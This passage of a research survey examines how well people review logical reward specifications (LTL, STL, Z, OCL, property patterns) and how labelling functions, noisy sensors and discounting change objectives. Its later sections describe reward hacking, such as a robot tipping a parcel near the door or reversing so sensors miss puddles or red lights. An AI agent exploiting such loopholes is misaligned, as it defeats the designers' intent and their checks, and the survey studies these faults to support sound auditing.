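### Two misreadings of "until"

Many mistakes came from U, the "until" operator. To find out what people thought it meant, Greenman and colleagues showed them short traces and asked whether each one satisfied a formula. Two misreadings stood out. In the weak reading, the right-hand side of U never has to become true. In the exclusive reading, the left-hand side has to stop being true when the right-hand side becomes true.

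Suppose the formula for the parcel robot is "holding U delivered", where "holding" means that the parcel is in its gripper. Here is how the readings differ on three runs of three steps:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Correct reading | Weak reading | Exclusive reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holding | holding | delivered | true | true | true |
| holding | holding | holding and delivered | true | true | false |
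| holding | holding | holding | false | true | false |

A reviewer with the exclusive reading would think the formula requires the robot to let go of the parcel. But the second run, in which the robot is at the right address with the parcel still in its gripper, satisfies the formula. Everyday English encourages this mistake. *Eventually, Understanding*, a slide deck by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), includes the formula "not(cookie) until homework-done", which bans cookies before the homework is finished and allows them afterwards. In the exclusive reading, someone would have to eat a cookie at the moment the homework is done.

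A reviewer with the weak reading can also miss a different fault. Suppose every route to the address is wet, and the owner wants the robot to stay where it is. Staying put doesn't satisfy "(not wet) U delivered", but the reviewer would think it does, and would approve an objective that gives the robot no reason to stay.

Half of the 57 students had the weak reading, as did nine of the 11 who thought aloud. It appeared in only two of the researchers' answers to the trace questions, but each researcher saw just four randomly drawn questions. The exclusive reading was rarer than the weak one.

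### Reading in what isn't there

A formula without a temporal operator describes only the first step of a run, so "not wet" means that the robot starts on a dry floor. Some participants also thought such formulas applied at every step. In two of the three groups, most of these mistakes came from one formula, which means that if the red light is on at the first step, it is on again at the fourth. An engineer who wants the robot to leave any wet cell immediately might similarly write "wet → X (not wet)" and forget the G in front. A reviewer who assumes the formula applies at every step won't notice that the G is missing.

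Some students also assumed that a proposition keeps its value unless the formula changes it. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, suspected the same habit in people reading Z, an older notation that uses set theory and logic to describe how a program's operations change its state. They tested 25 students who had studied Z for about two months:

| What the questions tested | Correct answers |
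|---|---|
| Mathematical symbols | 89% |
| Logical implications ("if A, then B") | 79% |
| Operations that leave part of the result unspecified | 63% |

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the incomplete operations as programs, in which a variable keeps its value unless an instruction changes it. In a specification, however, anything not ruled out is allowed. This habit could easily mislead someone reviewing "(not wet) U delivered". The formula doesn't restrict what happens after delivery, but a programmer might assume that the robot stays dry.

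Researchers disagree about how well people trained in the Z notation reason with it. In the 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot studied computer scientists trained in Z. According to Siu and colleagues, the participants often fell back on the shortcuts people use in ordinary language, particularly when a specification mentioned real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reply that their students handled most implications well, getting 83 per cent right when there was a single implication and 66 per cent when one implication was inside another.

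Siu and colleagues object that all 25 students in Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's study were taking a course on the subject, and that they did best at recognising symbols. The students also had to say which results would follow from a small specification and some input. That task is closer to scoring one run than to validating an objective, so the results don't contradict the finding that people reason badly about specifications in other settings.

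The most encouraging result comes from people with no training in logic. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that finds video clips of a simulated self-driving car. Users choose from drop-down menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the software turns their choices into a formula in a restricted version of LTL. After about ten minutes of training, 40 people recruited online answered six multiple-choice questions by matching such queries to clips or to English descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent chose correctly from four options.

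These participants read menus instead of formulas, and each video question was about a single clip, but their mistakes are still informative. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", so people can misread even a proposition with a plain name. Others ignored the condition on what should happen between the start and the end of the clip, and an objective's safety rules are often conditions of this kind.

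Reinforcement learning runs usually end, and LTL has slightly different rules for finite runs. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey about this finite version of LTL. The survey covered three groups who already knew LTL and found mistakes even among experts. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor that some of the same researchers built to correct such misunderstandings.

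### Judging every permitted plan

Someone who reads a formula perfectly can still fail to see what it allows. Siu and colleagues tested this directly in their capture-the-flag experiment with 62 participants, some of them public volunteers and others recruited from formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 cases drawn at random from a pool of 60. To win, the blue team had to bring a flag home without running into red players, who never moved.

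Participants could answer that a specification was valid (blue always wins), that blue could lose, or that no plan was possible. They received $5 for taking part and 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the highest score.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give an expected score of 33 per cent. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have an expected score of 50 per cent, which is higher than the participants' average.

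Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. Siu and colleagues presented the specifications in three formats:

- the raw STL formula
- English words in place of the symbols, with each proposition on its own line
- a decision tree

The format had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English version. The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect either, although there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on the more complex ones. All the specifications were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

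People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation between familiarity and score was only 0.28. Siu and colleagues note that experts in formal methods rarely practise checking specifications by hand, and suggest that experience in auditing or quality assurance might help more.

### Asking people to show their work

If reviewers stop looking once they find one acceptable plan, making them explore might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory. In their game, a blue robot had 30 steps to reach a target without coming within one square of a red player. For each of ten specifications, participants chose between two answers, that the robot always wins or that it can lose.

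One group simply judged whether each specification was valid. The other two had to draw example trajectories first. They needed three winning trajectories that satisfied the specification to call it valid, or one losing trajectory that satisfied it to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked each trajectory and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
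|---|---|---|
| No trajectories required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat chance, but the differences between them were not statistically significant, even though drawing trajectories roughly doubled the time people spent. Of the 55 people who completed the experiment, Hurley and colleagues analysed four separately because they were thinking aloud, and excluded eight who had evidently given up, which left only 13 to 15 people in each group. With groups this small, the 5-point gap between the top and bottom rows has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so drawing trajectories could still have a useful effect. Excluding the people who gave up probably raised the averages.

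People who answered correctly were more likely than those who answered incorrectly to have drawn trajectories that satisfied the specification when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid. Those who drew satisfying trajectories but wrongly answered "valid" had understood the constraints well enough to meet them, but had concluded from a few winning trajectories that every permitted trajectory would win. Some of the people who correctly answered "invalid" were presumably lucky, because the losing trajectory they drew broke the specification.

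One participant had a better strategy, close to what a solver does. The participant "imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged" and, if the robot couldn't get tagged, checked whether it could fail to reach the target in time.

### Comparing 45 and 65 per cent

The average score was 45 per cent in the first experiment and 65 per cent across all three groups in the second. But the second experiment offered two answers instead of three, so random guessing would score 50 per cent rather than 33.

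A rough way to adjust for this is to suppose that people know the answer in a share k of cases and guess at random among m options in the rest. Their accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

k is about 0.18 when a = 0.45 and m = 3, and 0.30 when a = 0.65 and m = 2. The gap is 20 percentage points in a but only about 12 in k. The adjustment is crude because people who don't know the answer may favour one option instead of guessing at random.

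Hurley and colleagues also wrote "always" and "eventually" in words and left out U, the operator that caused so much trouble in the LTL tests. Their specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols. The two experiments used different games, participants and exclusion rules, so even the adjusted gap doesn't show that reviewers improved. Still, both results suggest that a person working alone would approve many faulty specifications.

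### Approving too often, with too much confidence

In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, participants were much more likely to judge a specification valid than invalid, both when it was valid and when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this affirmation bias. In an audit, accepting a faulty specification is worse than rejecting a valid one, because the faults that reviewers miss go into training.

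Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed the trace questions from the LTL study. People were generally good at deciding whether a trace satisfied a formula. Correct answers significantly outnumbered incorrect ones in every case except one, which involved traces that didn't satisfy the formula.

The bias did not clearly reappear in the follow-up by Hurley and colleagues, where accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The procedure may have counteracted it, because in two of the three groups approving a specification took more work than rejecting it. Participants in those groups needed three trajectories to call a specification valid but only one to call it invalid.

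No direct replication of either STL experiment seems to have appeared. In the closest recent study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with a language-model-written assertion about what the function should return. The programmers judged whether each assertion was correct. They recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones.

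One of the functions returns the items that two lists share, each listed once. Its faulty assertion fails whenever a shared item appears twice in the first list. Only 10 per cent of the people who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one recognised that it was right.

These results include both rates needed to judge an audit. The programmers detected 49 per cent of faults and raised false alarms on 26 per cent of sound assertions. If they reviewed 100 assertions of which 20 were faulty, they would approve about 69, including 10 faulty ones. About 15 per cent of the approved assertions would therefore be faulty, compared with 20 per cent before review.

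The comparison with formulas is imperfect. An assertion counted as faulty if it rejected correct output, whereas the STL experiments tested whether people noticed that a specification permitted bad behaviour. People may also tend to accept whatever a language model suggests. Kaufman and colleagues set out to study the effect of comments, and analysed the difference between correct and incorrect assertions only after noticing it in the data. Even so, people evidently approve too readily outside temporal logic as well.

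Their original question, whether comments help programmers read assertions, is also relevant because engineers often explain formulas in plain English. Comments that explained the assertions didn't make the programmers more accurate overall. Comments that left out part of an assertion made them less accurate than complete comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment.

Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in all three experiments. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, the 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were about equally confident, and very confident, whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in any of their groups. The Python programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5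 for both right and wrong answers. An organisation that asked for a second opinion only when a reviewer felt unsure would therefore miss many mistakes.

### How far the results apply to real audits

Defenders of logical objectives can object that the participants were too inexperienced to represent professional auditors. In the first STL experiment, 49 of the 62 participants rated their familiarity with formal methods below 4 out of 5. In the second, the average rating was 2, and only seven people rated theirs above 3. Everyone learned and completed the task in a single session. If Vinter and colleagues were right that years of experience matter most, results from an hour in a laboratory are weak evidence of how well a professional who has checked specifications for a decade would do. Such a professional might do much better, but neither experiment had enough of them to show it. The results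 for the 13 participants in the first experiment who were most familiar with formal methods give some reason to doubt that experience would help that much.

The tasks may also have removed one of the main advantages of a formula, which is that its author can choose propositions that suit the task. Camacho and colleagues recommend formal languages partly for this reason. Hurley and colleagues instead expressed every constraint as grid coordinates, such as limits on x and y between two times, because constraints on the distance to the target and to the red players would have made the answers obvious. A formula that uses "wet" is easier to review than one that lists the coordinates of every puddle, as long as the labelling function applies the word correctly.

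A stronger objection is that nobody in the STL experiments could use a solver. Both games have winning conditions that are easy to write in logic, so a solver could have answered every question and produced a losing plan wherever one existed. Hurley and colleagues accept that software could handle their task. They chose a simple intention so that they could mark the answers, and they argue that real intentions, such as watching out for nearby cyclists, are harder to write in logic. Someone would still have to translate those intentions before using a solver, and the researchers in the LTL study got 28 per cent of such translations wrong. Greenman and colleagues add that a tool can't expose a misunderstanding that affects both the formula and the system being checked.

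Defenders might also point out that the specifications were constraints on movement, not rewards. That difference matters mainly when the reward ranks some satisfying runs above others. If an agent earns 1 for any run that satisfies a formula and 0 for any other, training treats all satisfying runs as equally good, and the reviewer has to decide, as the participants did, whether every one of them is acceptable. If the reward also depends on speed or on by how wide a margin the run satisfies each condition, the reviewer has to work out which satisfying runs the agent will prefer, and neither experiment tested that.

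The experiments are therefore good evidence against the claim that people can validate a specification simply because it is written in logic. But they don't show that other forms of objective are easier to validate, because none of the participants in the STL experiments reviewed equivalent reward code or a learned reward model. We don't know whether they would have done better or worse than 45 or 65 per cent with those. The Python programmers accepted about half of the faulty assertions, even though they were working in a language they knew.

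## Whether formulas are easier to review than code

No published study seems to have tested whether logical objectives are easier to review than reward code or learned reward models by giving similar people the same task in each form, with or without planted faults. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers have compared formal notations with Java and with each other.

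### A road network in Z and in Java

In *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification*, Snook (2001) interviewed people who had used formal methods in industry. The interviewees thought ordinary software engineers had no real difficulty reading formal specifications, and one considered specifications no harder to understand than code. Snook and Rachel Harrison then tested this opinion.

Snook wrote a short Z specification of vehicles moving along roads and across junctions, then a Java program with the same behaviour and a matching structure. Neither had comments. The readers were 36 second-year computer science students who had taken a course on formal methods and one of similar length on Java. Half, chosen at random, received the specification, and the other half received the program. They had to describe what the whole text represented in the real world, and then what one named part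 represented. A marker who didn't know which version a student had read gave one mark for each of 22 listed points that the student mentioned.

The Java readers averaged about 8.9 marks and the Z readers about 8.3, though the Z readers earned slightly more marks per minute on average. Snook concludes that formal specifications are no harder to understand than code, but with 18 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a lead of 1.6 marks for Z to a lead of 2.6 marks for Java. Both groups missed more than half of the points on the list.

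The comparison may have been unfair to Z. The students had probably read more code than formal notation, and Snook had programmed for about 20 years but had almost no experience writing specifications. Experts who saw the specification said it looked derived from the program, although he had written it first. A specification that follows the structure of a program loses some of the brevity that advocates of logic value.

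The most useful result for auditors came by accident, from three errors that Snook later discovered in the Z specification. He had tested the Java program by running it, but had checked the specification only by reading it. Two of the errors were minor slips in notation. The third was more serious, because two parts of the specification used another part as if it were a function, which it wasn't. None of the 18 Z readers commented on any of the errors, and Snook assumes that they guessed what he had meant. Guessing helps a reader understand a specification, but an auditor who does it will approve the fault. Nobody had asked these students to look for errors, so the result isn't a detection rate. Snook later corrected the specification and ran it through a type checker, a program that finds errors of this kind automatically.

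### Writing rules for a bank

The Object Constraint Language, or OCL, is a declarative language for stating rules about the data in a software design. Suppose a bank requires all its customers to be employed. In OCL, an engineer can write:

```
context Bank
inv: self.customer->forAll(c | c.isEmployed)
```

The Java version has to go through the customers one at a time:

```java
public boolean constraint(Bank b) {
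    for (Customer c : b.customer)
        if (!c.isEmployed) return false;
    return true;
}
```

In *Empirically evaluating OCL and Java for specifying constraints on UML models*, Yue and Ali (2016) had 29 graduate students translate rules from English into OCL and Java. The students worked with pen and paper and had about ten minutes per rule. Each student wrote ten rules for a bank in one language and ten for a commercial video-conferencing system in the other.

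| Average score | OCL | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the rule that the answer covered | 91% | 89% |
| Agreement with the intended meaning | 71% | 73% |
| Unnecessary parts | 2% | 4% |

Yue and Ali found little difference overall, but recommend OCL because its scores held steady as the rules became more complex. The evidence for this advice is weak, because the Java scores for meaning fell by 12 or 13 percentage points on rules of medium complexity but recovered on the most complex ones. Yue and Ali suggest that the students had gained experience by then.

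They also took 100 answers that had received full marks for meaning, 50 in each language, and entered them into software tools. The tools found errors in 27 of the OCL answers and 19 of the Java answers. Most of the OCL errors were syntax errors, which the markers had deliberately ignored.

Writing a rule is a different skill from reviewing one, but a reviewer who uses a solver needs both, because they have to write the property it checks. In one example, a customer could have a savings account only if they also had a current account. A student wrote the OCL version backwards, requiring everyone with a current account to have a savings account. A solver given that version would have checked the wrong property.

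In *The Usage of Constraint Specification Languages*, Maraee and Sturm (2019) tested how well 68 undergraduates read and wrote rules in OCL, Java and plain English. The students worked fastest with English but wrote more accurate new rules with OCL, especially in complex settings. In the researchers' later experiment, 110 students understood and wrote rules better in OCL than in Java, although they felt more confident with Java. This is the best direct evidence that people can find a declarative notation easier to read than code. But the rules concerned data at a single moment, so the students didn't have to read or write "until" or any other temporal operator.

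More broadly, Klanten, Hanenberg and colleagues write in *Readability of Domain-Specific Languages* that it remains mostly unclear how much special-purpose languages, such as the database language SQL, help people read and write code.

### One rule in three notations

One alternative to writing temporal logic directly is to use property specification patterns, which Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected in the late 1990s. Each pattern is a short phrase in restricted English for a common engineering requirement, such as "a never occurs" or "a precedes b". Software can translate the patterns into LTL, so a solver can still check them.

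Another is the event processing language (EPL), the query language of Esper, a program that monitors streams of events. In the version researchers have tested, a specification has a current status, such as "temporarily satisfied", and a list of queries. When a query matches the events so far, the status changes.

Suppose the parcel robot must not deliver a parcel before scanning it. Here is the rule in each notation:

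| Notation | The rule |
|---|---|
| LTL | ((not delivered) U scanned) or G (not delivered) |
| Pattern | scanned precedes delivered |
| EPL | Start as temporarily satisfied. If "not delivered until scanned" matches, change to permanently satisfied. If "not scanned until delivered" matches, change to permanently violated. |

The first half of the LTL formula alone would require a scan. The formula needs its second half because a robot that never delivers anything hasn't broken the rule, even if it never scans the parcel. A reader who takes "precedes" in its everyday sense might wrongly think that both events have to happen.

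Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, compared how well people understand LTL, EPL and patterns. Across two experiments with 216 participants, each person worked with one notation and judged whether the truth value shown for a specification and a trace was correct. In both experiments, patterns were significantly easier to understand than EPL, and EPL was significantly easier than LTL. Every question concerned a single trace, so the experiments tested scoring rather than validation.

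In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) tested how well 215 students at the University of Vienna could write specifications for five requirements from banking, medicine and construction. One requirement was that once lead has been found in a building, a certified renovator must be present during any cleaning until the renovation ends. Each student received training material for one of the three notations a week in advance and could bring notes. Three experts graded every answer separately and discussed any large differences.

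The table gives the average scores for meaning, after Czepa and colleagues had excluded eight people:

| Participants | LTL | EPL | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Students from either group with at least a year in industry | 31% | 44% | 49% |

LTL came last in every row, and the difference from each of the other two notations was statistically significant. The difference between EPL and patterns was significant only for the bachelor's students. The three notations took about the same amount of time. Among the master's students, LTL users agreed 46 per cent of the time that their answer was correct, compared with 51 per cent for pattern users, so the two groups differed much less in confidence than in scores.

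The tasks may have favoured patterns, because two of the five came from work by Elgammal and colleagues, who had built their own specification language on the same patterns. Requirements that match no pattern would presumably be harder to express. For those, Czepa and colleagues suggest using EPL or adding a pattern to the collection. Even with patterns, the average answer earned only about half the marks.

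Czepa and colleagues also made a mistake with U. They give "(not activity 2) U activity 1" as a correct translation of "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". By their own definition of U, the formula also requires activity 1 to happen at some point, which the sentence doesn't. Many of the students tested by Greenman and colleagues made the same mistake of reading U in a weak sense, without this requirement.

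### Why plain words may or may not help

Patterns have been successful, but in the STL experiment by Siu and colleagues, replacing a formula's symbols one by one with English words made no significant difference. The reason may be that this kept the formula's structure, whereas a pattern replaces a whole arrangement of operators with one phrase, so the reader no longer has to work out how they interact. The STL participants also had a different task, because they had to judge every permitted plan. Patterns might not have helped them either, and nobody seems to have tested this.

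Even within ordinary logic, the same statement can take several forms. For example, "not (wet or late)" means the same as "(not wet) and (not late)". Serena Booth, Christian Muise and Julie Shah (2019) tested how well people understood explanations in different logical forms, using examples from highway driving, emergency triage and a finger-counting game. The subject matter, the formula's size and the use of negated connectives, as in "not (wet or late)", significantly affected comprehension. The formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability predicted comprehension poorly.

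An engineer could therefore give reviewers the version without negated connectives and use an equivalence check to prove that the meaning hasn't changed. The effect of subject matter is harder to deal with when comparing notations, because a result from examples about bank accounts or road junctions may not hold for robots.

### From rules to rewards

For someone choosing how to write a logical objective, the case for patterns over raw LTL is fairly strong. The original parcel formula, "(not wet) U delivered", could become two lines:

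- delivered occurs
- before delivered [wet never occurs]

Together, these lines mean the same as the formula, but the requirement to deliver, which people miss when they give U its weak reading, now has its own line. The word "before" may prompt a reviewer to ask about the drive home. If the owner wants the robot to stay dry throughout, the second line becomes "wet never occurs".

Patterns can also spare people from writing a difficult formula, such as the one for "exactly once" that some researchers got wrong. An engineer can instead write "delivered occurs" and "delivered occurs at most 1 time". A reviewer can read these lines while a solver checks their LTL translation. This works only if the translation is correct, but people have to verify the translation rules only once for each pattern and can then reuse them for every objective.

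The results for EPL may be relevant to reward machines. EPL specifications and reward machines both keep track of a current status and list the events that change it, whereas readers of an LTL formula have to work out what each event does. If that difference explains why EPL did better than LTL, people may find a small reward machine easier to read than the equivalent formula. Czepa and Zdun had predicted EPL's advantage for a similar reason, but they didn't test automata.

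The evidence that logic is easier to review than code is much weaker. Z did about as well as Java in a small experiment, and OCL did as well or better. Neither is a temporal logic, and the experiments that included LTL didn't include ordinary code. We can't combine the results into a ranking, because the participants, tasks and scoring differed each time. The advantage of patterns over LTL doesn't show that patterns are easier to review than Python, though they might be.

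The Java in these experiments was also easier to judge than most reward code. In the OCL comparison, the Java functions returned only true or false. A reward function returns numbers that add up over a run, and their relative sizes can be wrong, as in the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues studied. A logical objective that gives a single reward for success avoids this problem, but once an engineer adds penalties or weights several formulas differently, the reviewer has to do the same arithmetic as with code.

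## How much of the objective lies outside the formula

A reviewer can read a formula correctly and still not know what makes its propositions true. The agent earns its reward when the labelling function outputs the right propositions in the right order, whether or not the events have really happened. If M is the formula or reward machine and L is the labelling function, the reward for a run of n steps is

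$$R = M\big(L(\text{step }1),\,L(\text{step }2),\,\dots,\,L(\text{step }n)\big)$$

Two systems with the same M and different labelling functions have different objectives, but a solver that compares only their formulas will report that they are equivalent.

### A parcel in the corridor

Suppose the parcel robot delivers to an office and carries the parcel on a tray with a built-in scale. An engineer writes this labelling function:

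```python
def labels(state):
    props = set()
    if state.moisture[state.cell] > 0.3:
        props.add("wet")
    if state.tray_kg < 0.1 and state.metres_to_door < 2.0:
        props.add("delivered")
    return props
```

The engineer assumed that an empty tray near the office door means someone has taken the parcel. But the robot can also empty the tray by tipping the parcel onto the corridor floor a metre from the door. If the robot has stayed dry, that run satisfies the improved formula, "F delivered and G (not wet)", which requires it to avoid puddles throughout, and earns the full reward.

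Training may well favour this shortcut. If nobody opens the door in one run out of ten, a robot that waits for someone succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while one that tips the parcel out always succeeds. The function also treats a tray holding a parcel lighter than 100 grams as empty, so the robot can get credit for delivering such a parcel by driving to the door and keeping it.

A solver can't find either fault, because it works only with the labels. A person could find both by reading the function and thinking of unusual cases, but that is the same kind of work as reviewing reward code.

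Engineers can move almost any part of an objective into the labelling function. At one extreme, the formula is just "F task_done", and a program or neural network determines what "task_done" means. A short formula may therefore be short only because the difficult parts are in the labelling function. At the other extreme, the propositions are simple limits on coordinates, as in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, and the formula contains nearly all of the objective but is hard to read.

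### Accurate sensors and wrong labels

The corridor fault lies in the definition, so better sensors wouldn't fix it. Real sensors add further mistakes. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that because practical systems often rely on images and other partial views of the world, their labelling functions are "by necessity, noisy and uncertain".

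Even an accurate sensor can produce unreliable labels when the event it detects is rare. Parac and colleagues give an example from a simulated office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The robot's coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, both where there is coffee and where there isn't. If the robot took 100 readings in every cell, it would get about 198 correct detections and 106 false ones. So each detection has only a 65 per cent chance of being correct.

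Software can allow for this by estimating the probability that the reward machine is in each of its states, instead of treating every detection as certain. Parac and colleagues' system also calculates rewards from these estimates. The agent's reward is any rise in the probability that the task is complete, minus any rise in the probability that it has failed.

This creates a loophole. If the robot stays where it is for two more steps and gets the same reading each time, the estimated probability that it has coffee rises from 65 to 88 and then to 96 per cent, although it has learned nothing new. It would then receive nearly 50 per cent more reward for walking on to the office. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the flaw but report that it had little practical effect in their experiments.

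In an earlier study, agents did exploit errors of this kind. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, simulated a mining robot that earned 1 for taking gold to a depot and lost 0.05 for every move. It couldn't tell for certain which squares contained gold. They compared several ways of tracking whether the robot had any:

- Rounding treats a square as gold if its estimated probability is at least 50 per cent. This worked well while the errors were small, but failed whenever an error put a square on the wrong side of the threshold.
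- Independent updating raises the estimate after every dig, as if each dig were new evidence. This did poorly overall, and the agents usually dug the same square repeatedly.
- A corrected version of updating takes into account that digging the same square again gives the same result. This was much more robust.

In the 2024 version of the problem, Li and colleagues include a worthless square to which the robot assigns a 60 per cent probability of containing gold. If the robot treated each dig as independent, three digs there would raise its estimate to about 94 per cent (1 − 0.4³).

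The gold-mining result is easy to overstate because the true labels determined the reward. A robot that kept digging in the wrong place was exploiting an error in its own record of progress, and it failed the task instead of collecting undeserved reward. If the robot's estimates had also determined the reward, as they do in the system by Parac and colleagues, the digging would presumably have earned reward.

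Even the best possible detector can't always prevent such problems, because the agent can't always observe the relevant facts. In another of the 2022 tasks, a car has to pass a traffic light but can only see ahead. If it reverses through the junction, it can't see the light, which is red about 36 per cent of the time. The method rounds 36 per cent down to "not red", so reversing through the junction never counts as running a red light. Li and colleagues found that agents using this method failed the task completely. A parcel robot with a forward-facing moisture sensor could likewise avoid the label "wet" by backing through puddles.

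### Longer tasks and learned detectors

These small problems show that labelling errors can mislead an agent, but they were designed to show this. Two later studies measured how much error agents can tolerate when the software must also learn the reward machine from noisy labels.

In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) tested agents in the simulated office with noise set so that a detection was correct 90, 80 or 50 per cent of the time. When the noise affected only the first event in a task, agents mostly did about as well as those with hand-written machines. The exceptions were the noisiest version of a task with two pickups and the two noisiest versions of a route with four stops. When every relevant sensor was noisy, even fetching one coffee became difficult. At 50 per cent, training didn't finish within 24 hours, and the paper puts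 the practical limit at about 75 per cent.

Task length also matters. When Parac and colleagues set sensor confidence to 80 per cent and lengthened the route in their 2026 study, agents did well with up to three stops, worse with four and very badly with five. If each detection is independently right 80 per cent of the time, all three are right in 51 per cent of runs and all five in only 33 per cent. With so few error-free examples, the software struggled to learn the correct machine.

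The test most useful to auditors replaced the artificial noise with simple classifiers trained on data from 1,000 random runs. The classifiers' accuracy varied widely. The table shows their average F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of real events detected. A perfect score is 1.

| Proposition | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| mail | 0.95 |
| coffee | 0.94 |
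| office | 0.72 |
| decorations | 0.59 |

The worst classifier was the one for the task's only prohibition, that the robot must never step on the decorations. Agents fell short of the best performance even with a correct, hand-written reward machine. A reviewer could have correctly approved that machine without learning anything about the part that was failing.

Learning the reward machine from labels can also put errors into the part that people read. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the robot can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Software looking for a simple explanation of successful runs would leave coffee out, because reaching the office already predicts success. The omission has no effect until another route to the office opens, and then the robot could be rewarded for arriving without coffee.

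All these studies assume that a correct labelling function exists and measure what happens when sensor-based labels differ from it. They provide no evidence of how often engineers write a definition that is wrong even when every sensor works, like the one for "delivered".

### Labels from a foundation model

Li and colleagues (2024) suggest that a pretrained foundation model (a large general-purpose model) could supply the labels. For the parcel robot, a model that handles images and text could receive a camera frame with the question "Has the robot delivered the parcel?" This avoids the crude test with the tray and the door, but leaves no thresholds for a reviewer to read.

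An auditor could still inspect the exact question, the model version, the choice of camera frames and the rule that converts an answer into true or false. If the supplier updates the model, the objective may change while the formula stays the same, so the auditor's approval should name the version.

The auditor could also photograph staged scenes, with the parcel on a desk, in the corridor or in the wrong office, and compare the model's answers with the facts. Taking the majority answer across several frames helps less when the model repeats its mistakes. If each answer is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 99 per cent of the time, but the figure stays at 90 per cent if the model makes the same mistake on all five frames. Li and colleagues warn that errors from repeated queries are correlated.

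Tests before training may also overestimate the model's reliability, because training will push the agent toward scenes that fool the model. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, the weak judge became less reliable on medical questions as training went on.

### From true or false to a number

Even with perfect labels, translating a formula into reward can change the objective. The translation is exact if runs are finite and undiscounted and each run that satisfies the formula earns a single reward of 1, because the average reward then equals the probability of satisfying the formula.

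Discounting changes this. Suppose the parcel robot can take a ten-step route that is wet in 5 per cent of runs or a 30-step route that is always dry. It uses the original reward machine, which gives 1 for a dry delivery. Each reward shrinks by the discount factor for every step before it:

| Discount factor | Ten-step route | 30-step route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 30-step |
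| 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 30-step |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.75 | ten-step |
| 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.41 | ten-step |

The noisy-label experiments used discount factors of 0.97 and 0.99, both ordinary values. To save 20 steps, the robot would accept up to an 18 per cent chance of a wet floor at 0.99, and up to 46 per cent at 0.97. The formula has no term for speed, whereas the reward code at least shows its penalty of 0.5 per step. Reward code also has a discount factor, and a reviewer needs to know it for either form.

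An auditor can calculate how much discounting could distort the ranking of policies. If every run lasts at most N steps, a policy that satisfies the formula with probability p has a discounted value between γ^(N−1) p and p, where γ is the discount factor. With 30 steps and a factor of 0.999, a policy that always succeeds therefore has a higher discounted value than any policy that succeeds less than 97 per cent of the time.

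Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2022 that, for runs without a time limit, a learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment after a finite amount of training only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true.

STL's robustness score, the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula, introduces a different problem. For "always stay at least 0.2 metres from the wall", the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 0.2. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula and a negative one means that it doesn't, so the score never ranks a violating run above a satisfying one. Averages can do so for policies, however:

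- A cautious robot always keeps exactly 0.25 metres away, for an average score of 0.05.
- A second robot keeps 0.8 metres away in nine runs out of ten and touches the wall in the tenth. Its average is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52.

Training on the average would favour the robot that hits the wall. The choice of units also affects the score. When a formula joins two conditions with "and", its score is the smaller of the two margins. A run with 0.05 metres to spare from the wall and 0.1 to spare on the moisture reading scores 0.05. If an engineer switches to centimetres, the distance margin becomes 5 and the score becomes 0.1, the moisture margin, although the conditions mean the same as before.

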